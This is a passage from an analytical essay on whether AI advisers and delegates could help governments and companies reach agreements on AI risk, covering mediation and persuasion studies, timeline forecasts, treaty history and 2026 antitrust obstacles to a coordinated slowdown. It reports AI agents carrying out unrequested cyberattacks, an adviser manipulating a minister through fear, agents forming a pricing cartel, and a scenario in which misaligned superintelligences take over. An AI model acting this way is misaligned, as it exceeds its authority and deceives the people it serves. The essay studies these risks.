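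The models Liu tested were not the strongest of 2026, and they had little or no time to reason. Better models will probably make fewer mistakes. But neither clearer instructions nor a safeguard written in code helped much with the one model on which Liu tried them. The number of deals an agent closed was also a poor guide to whether its principal had allowed any particular deal.

When the rule-based program added one sentence revealing the lowest offer it could accept, its share of the available gain fell from 70 per cent to nothing, because the simulated opponent then offered exactly that amount. Liu made this opponent harsher than today's AI negotiators usually are. Public debate can reveal a country's limits in the same way. If A's legislature announces that it will accept 60 inspections, B has no reason to offer 65. Schelling's tied hands help only if the country would be happy to end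 up with the limit that becomes public.

### Mediation by AI

A mediator works for all the parties, so it can look for terms that each of them would approve. Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine" was an early attempt, described in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024). Members of a small group each wrote down their opinion on a political question. The AI drafted several statements the group might agree on, predicted how each member would rank them, and presented the one that would win under a voting rule. The members criticised this statement, and the AI revised it.

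In a study of 5,734 people in Britain, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and rated them clearer and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average after the process. The successful statements gave weight to dissenting members while reflecting the majority's view.

That is encouraging for reaching agreement at home, where leaders have to find words that enough people can accept. But the participants only had to endorse a statement, not give up a weapon, pay a tax or live next to a power station. They also were not enemies, so the experiment does not show whether a mediator could overcome the suspicion that made Americans reject Gorbachev's plan.

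Later work has moved closer to bargaining. Kobiella and colleagues (2025), cited by Zhu and colleagues, found that an AI moderator could make a multi-party negotiation seem fairer and more efficient to participants. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett and colleagues (2025) trained AI models to stand in for individual members of groups seeking common ground, and judged the models by whether the group would reach the same result with them as with the real people.

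A mediator could use AI stand-ins for citizens to test thousands of draft treaties overnight. The results could show a government which version its citizens would probably support, but the citizens would not have agreed to anything. Someone would still have to put the chosen draft to real voters, who might object that they had not been consulted.

### An adviser that changes its principal's mind

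If a principal refuses a good deal, its AI can look for a better deal or try to change the principal's mind. Changing the principal's mind might be easier. The 2025 critic who thought an adviser would need immense persuasive power was in effect asking for an adviser that could do this.

AI can change minds about facts. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a chatbot that offered detailed counter-evidence. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. If a minister opposes a treaty because she puts the risk of catastrophe at 2 per cent, and her adviser has good evidence that it is 20 per cent, showing her that evidence is part of the adviser's job.

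Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. Additional training made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, but the methods that worked best also tended to make their claims less accurate. An AI adviser trained to persuade people to support good treaties might therefore do so with bad arguments.

Christiano's definition of alignment is unclear when the AI can influence what its operator wants. Suppose an AI adviser knows that a minister is terrified of blame, and wins her vote for a treaty by describing the headlines that would follow a disaster. She votes as she would have after reading the evidence, but she has not judged the treaty, and the adviser could win her vote for a bad treaty in the same way. The adviser would serve her more faithfully by asking beforehand which kinds of argument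 she wants to hear, and by also showing her the best case against the treaty.

In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit wrote that economic solutions to gradual disempowerment ignore where people's preferences come from. If AI systems write most of what people read, the public may want whatever those systems have taught it to want, and its loyal AI delegates will bargain for that. The delegates may also be open to influence. Commenting on *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, Kulveit imagined that his representative was a model like GPT-4 while the government ran tens of thousands of copies of a much stronger one. He expected the government to convince his representative of whatever it liked.

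As a partial safeguard, Greenblatt's proposal let people tell their representatives to stop pointing out mistakes. This respects people's authority over their own minds, but it also means that a leader who would rather not hear about a treaty can tell the adviser to drop the subject, and a loyal adviser will obey.

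## Whether institutions can be built in time

A deal that people find, can enforce and are willing to sign still has to take effect in time to prevent the disaster. Whether that happens depends on how fast AI improves and how fast companies and governments can reach agreements.

### How soon highly capable AI may arrive

The AI Futures Project, a research group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

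An estimate from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, influenced Lifland and colleagues most. METR thought Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of that happening by November at less than 4 per cent. They then estimated the arrival date in several ways.

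| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Their full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending recent gains in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in AI's effect on software research | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

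The methods share a good deal of evidence, much of it about one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent forecasts would be. The group's dates have also moved quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change in August, but the dates moved again in November. If a government began treaty talks based on one of these forecasts, the forecast could easily change before the delegations' second meeting.

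Others expect a much longer wait. In a debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 27 November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

If dangerous AI arrives later, that helps the optimistic argument only a little, because AI advisers may not get more time to work. Suppose AI that can design and check a treaty arrives six months before AI that could cause a catastrophe. The advisers then have six months to help, whether the catastrophe becomes possible in 2027 or in 2040. The extra thirteen years are useful only if people spend them building institutions themselves, with whatever weaker AI they have.

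### How long two treaties took

The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, are among the most successful agreements on global dangers, but both took more than a decade to establish.

| Stage | Montreal Protocol | Non-Proliferation Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Warning or first proposal | June 1974: chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warn that CFC gases could destroy ozone | October 1958: Ireland asks the United Nations to act against the spread of nuclear weapons |
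| Agreement in principle | March 1985: Vienna Convention, with no binding limits | December 1961: UN General Assembly backs the idea |
| Text ready to sign | September 1987 | July 1968 |
| In force | January 1989 | March 1970 |
| Total | About 14½ years | About 11½ years |

The totals depend on the starting date. In 1945, scientists on the American bomb project warned of a nuclear arms race, and counting from then would more than double the second total. For AI, one possible starting point is March 2023, when an open letter called for a pause on the largest experiments. At the Montreal Protocol's pace, a treaty would then take effect in 2037, before Erdil's median date and about a decade after the one the AI Futures Project expects.

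AI could have shortened some of these stages. British scientists revealed the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, when they published years of ground measurements. A NASA satellite had recorded the same low values, but the processing software had flagged them as probable errors. A capable AI analysing both sets of data might have found the hole several years earlier. It could also have modelled the damage and compared substitutes for CFCs, work that occupied scientists and companies for much of the 1970s and 1980s.

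AI is also well suited to drafting, but drafting was a small part of the delay. The formal talks on the Montreal Protocol lasted about nine months. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union put forward identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with the article on inspections left blank. They did not agree on that article until January 1968. The problem was whether Western European countries could keep being inspected by their own agency, Euratom, which the Soviet Union did not trust. An AI might have found the compromise sooner, but the governments would still have had to decide whether they could accept it.

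Ratification is harder to speed up. The Montreal Protocol took effect 15½ months after governments adopted it, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty 20 months after it opened for signature. The US Senate postponed its vote on the Non-Proliferation Treaty after Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, and approved the treaty in March 1969. More analysis would not have removed the senators' reason for waiting. If AI delegates had a perfect treaty ready for leaders to sign on 1 January 2027, it would take effect in April 2028 at the Montreal Protocol's pace and in September 2028 at the Non-Proliferation Treaty's. Most of the dates in the forecast table come earlier.

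The Partial Test Ban Treaty is the best precedent for the view that a few great powers can act quickly once they want to. American, Soviet and British negotiators settled its text in less than two weeks in July 1963, and it was in force by 10 October. But the three governments had been discussing a test ban since 1958, and the treaty covered only explosions that other countries could detect from outside. AI work is harder to monitor from outside, because a satellite can find a large data centre but can't tell what its computers are working on.

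Verification may therefore be the slowest technical step in an AI treaty. AI could help a great deal with it, for instance through the confidential monitoring that Forethought describes, but states would still need time to test the monitor and convince themselves that it was neutral. They could start before they had a treaty to verify. IFP, a think tank in Washington, recommends that the United States use its existing talks on AI with China to write joint guidelines and prepare verification measures now. That would get some of the slow work done before the emergency, and it does not depend on which forecast is right.

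### Why the optimists expect enough time

Shulman answers the worry about time by arguing that only a handful of governments have to agree, and the 1963 test ban supports this. Davidson likewise expected the few dozen people who control the leading states and AI companies to reach an agreement. He thought they were probably in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which makes stable cooperation possible. He suggested that, at worst, they could sit in a bunker while fierce competition went on above, and later take charge of the resources their AIs had won.

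Repeated interaction helps only as long as every player will be there for the next round. In Fearon's account of war, the rising state eventually no longer has to care about its reputation. Davidson's bunker also requires AIs that would still hand over the winnings afterwards, so it depends on how well they have stayed aligned in the meantime.

He argued that it would hold up, which was one reason he thought people could respond to gradual problems as they emerged. Societies would set millions of superintelligent AIs to work on alignment, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person. If the AIs were aligned well enough to make some progress, each generation would help align the next one better. If they were badly misaligned, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. He doubted that systems would stay somewhat misaligned for long without seeking power, the case in which he thought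 gradual disempowerment was most distinctive.

Davidson thought that people have to prepare for a coup or an AI takeover beforehand, but that most work on a slow loss of influence could wait until better tools were available.

This works if people keep the power to respond while they learn what they need to respond to. The dock workers in the earlier example would understand their position best after the machines had arrived, when a strike would no longer cost the owner anything. Voters and shareholders keep their formal rights longer than workers keep their bargaining power, so Davidson's argument is stronger for them. It is strongest for the leaders of states and companies, whose disempowerment he found hardest to imagine.

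*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), describes the most ambitious way of catching up late. In one of its two endings, "race", the American and Chinese superintelligences jointly design a new AI, Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is supposed to be enforcing a treaty between the two countries. Neither government can change that purpose afterwards by giving new orders or retraining the system. In the other ending, "slowdown", the two countries instead rely on computer chips built to comply with a treaty.

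An ordinary intent-aligned AI cannot bind the government it serves to a commitment. Consensus-1 is designed to solve this problem by not being intent-aligned with either government. Each government would have to be sure that neither its own AI nor the other's had hidden something in the design. In the race ending, both AIs are misaligned, and Consensus-1 later wipes out humanity. In a later variant of the scenario, the AIs on both sides advise their governments to build Consensus-1 with both countries' interests in mind, and the world flourishes.

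If loyal superintelligences could build such a system in weeks, a treaty would no longer need years of trust-building, but it would still need two governments willing to give up control permanently. That might be harder to get through a legislature than any arms treaty so far. Consensus-1 also comes late in the scenario, after both countries have built superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo helped write the scenario, but rather than wait that long, they and their colleagues now want an industry-wide pause as soon as possible, followed by an international agreement.

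### Agreements that have to come before the advisers

The AI Futures Project wants the agreement first because it doubts the advisers will be loyal. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave humanity in an extremely bad position. They also think China could probably steal the method for training such a system, and perhaps the system itself. If they are right, people need an agreement to get trustworthy advisers, so they can't wait for those advisers to negotiate it.

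A defender of the optimistic argument can fairly reply that this denies its starting assumption that AI is already intent-aligned. But AI has to become intent-aligned at some point, and people have to reach any agreements they need before then without its help. Shulman himself expected the more important coordination problems to arise early. The clearest case is probably a race that tempts companies to skip alignment work, because it determines whether there will be intent-aligned AI at all.

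Writers disagree about how long such an agreement would have to last. Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. American companies lead Chinese ones by much less than that, so he concludes the United States would probably need an international deal. Amodei estimates that democratic countries might manage much of the slowdown among themselves before Chinese companies caught up, though he too wants talks with China.

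Critics who worry about gradual disempowerment also think that good advisers will come too late because weaker AI will already have been changing institutions for years. Suppose a government gets a truthful, superhuman adviser in 2032. By then, weaker systems may be writing most of its regulations, companies with automated staff may be paying for most of the lobbying, and many voters may get their news from an assistant that a company designed to keep them talking. Few of the people the adviser needed to persuade might be able or willing to act on its advice, however honest it was.

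Davidson described a similar scenario while trying to make the best case for a view he doubted. In his sketch, about 20 companies in several rival blocs build the most advanced AI, and hundreds more adapt it for customers. Sellers learn to make their products subtly flattering and addictive. Most people come to prefer AIs that play down long-term risks, and they treat warnings from people who still use truthful AIs as attacks on their status. The cautious minority launches fewer companies, and its share of wealth shrinks. Davidson found the case more convincing than he had expected.

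Greenblatt expects self-interest to make people ask their AIs whether they are losing control, whereas in Davidson's sketch people could buy a truthful AI at any time and don't. People already pass up truthful sources for some of their news, but they also pay doctors and accountants for unwelcome facts when their health or money is at stake. They would probably listen more to an adviser that warned of losing a pension than to one that warned about humanity's share of the economy in 2060.

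### The attempt to slow down in 2026

Some of these questions became practical in 2026, when AI companies tried to coordinate on a slower pace and ran into antitrust law. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* had mentioned this obstacle in 2021, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) described companies' fear that regulators would act against them for working together.

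In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the American government to prepare to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, made a similar appeal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

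Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with much the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting the evaluators. Amodei thought some coordination between companies would need government support because it was legally difficult. He also said he had not wanted a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Shulman had made nearly the same case for pausing late.

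The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued on behalf of subscribers across the country, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The plaintiffs argued that when rivals agree to progress more slowly than they would under competition, customers get less for their money. They did not object to any company slowing down on its own.

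That distinction is a problem for anyone who sees the race as a prisoner's dilemma, because in the table for states A and B, holding back alone is the worst outcome for whoever does it. The subscribers' lawyers would let a company hold back on its own but forbid the agreement that makes holding back worthwhile. Their concern is serious, though, because a promise to slow down for safety would also be good cover for the kind of cartel that Anthropic's agents formed in the pricing game.

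American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever the reason for them. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. Safety has not been a reliable defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price and argued that low bids led to dangerous buildings.

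The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports antitrust experts' answers to questions about a coordinated slowdown. Almost none wanted Congress to write an exemption. One cited the engineers' case as a reason to doubt that regulators could trade off competition against safety at all. Another preferred direct regulation of AI companies. The most common answer was that existing law could be adequate if the agencies explained how they would apply it, for instance in a letter reviewing a specific plan.

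Such letters are probably the quickest remedy, because no legislature has to vote. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, published a proposal that the agencies state they would judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. Miller argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already had several legal ways to work together on safety. But an agreement to delay better products, which is what would slow a race, is much harder to defend than sharing research.

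The companies disagreed about whether to wait for permission. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations, while Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that companies could begin without one. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that earlier in the year senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill. By September the idea had lost political support. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption, and President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

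On 29 September, six leading AI companies joined Trump in signing a White House accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting companies police themselves. The accord came within 17 days of Amodei's essay but left out the limit on speed that had prompted the essay. The United States also took steps that month towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

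On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and described what Anthropic was doing in the meantime. He said the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and he wanted a law that made every company wait 60 to 90 days.

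The AI Futures Project estimated how much each measure would slow things down.

| Measure | Median delay in the model |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks for a superhuman AI researcher, 4 weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months and 3½ to 5 months |

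Lifland thinks the first figure is slightly too low, but a small figure makes sense because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. A model that starts training in January can use better methods than one that started in November. A six-week delay may therefore set the company back against its rivals by more than the time it gains for the world. Even the longest wait in the table would delay the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher by only about an eighth of the time between the Montreal Protocol's adoption and its taking effect.

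Still, Anthropic did hold back somewhat without an agreement, which would not happen in a strict prisoner's dilemma. Amodei's explanation is that responsible behaviour attracts employees and customers, and that rivals then copy it. The same episode suggests that this works for small sacrifices, but companies seem to want a guarantee before making larger ones. An article in Lawfare quoted a leading AI company's statement that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. That is nearly an assurance contract. The embedded evaluators could check compliance, but nobody has the authority to collect signatures, and a company that signed might face legal action.

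In 2026, four chief executives backed the same broad idea within a day, and better negotiators could hardly have improved on that. The companies were held up because they lacked legal permission and a government that wanted them to use it. They asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, but the administration saw the request as an attempt to protect their position, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

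An optimist could answer that the events of 2026 did not show whether loyal superhuman advisers would help, because officials had none. An adviser that Trump and Hawley trusted might have persuaded them that the danger was real, or shown them how to tell a safety agreement from a cartel. But the episode counts against relying on such advisers to arrive in time for the early agreements, since the companies building them already thought in September that they needed to slow down.

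Congress may still act, but as of 4 December 2026 none of its members' three major proposals, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, had become law. Each would create a federal regulator with the power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it on 1 January 2027, they would begin in July 2028.
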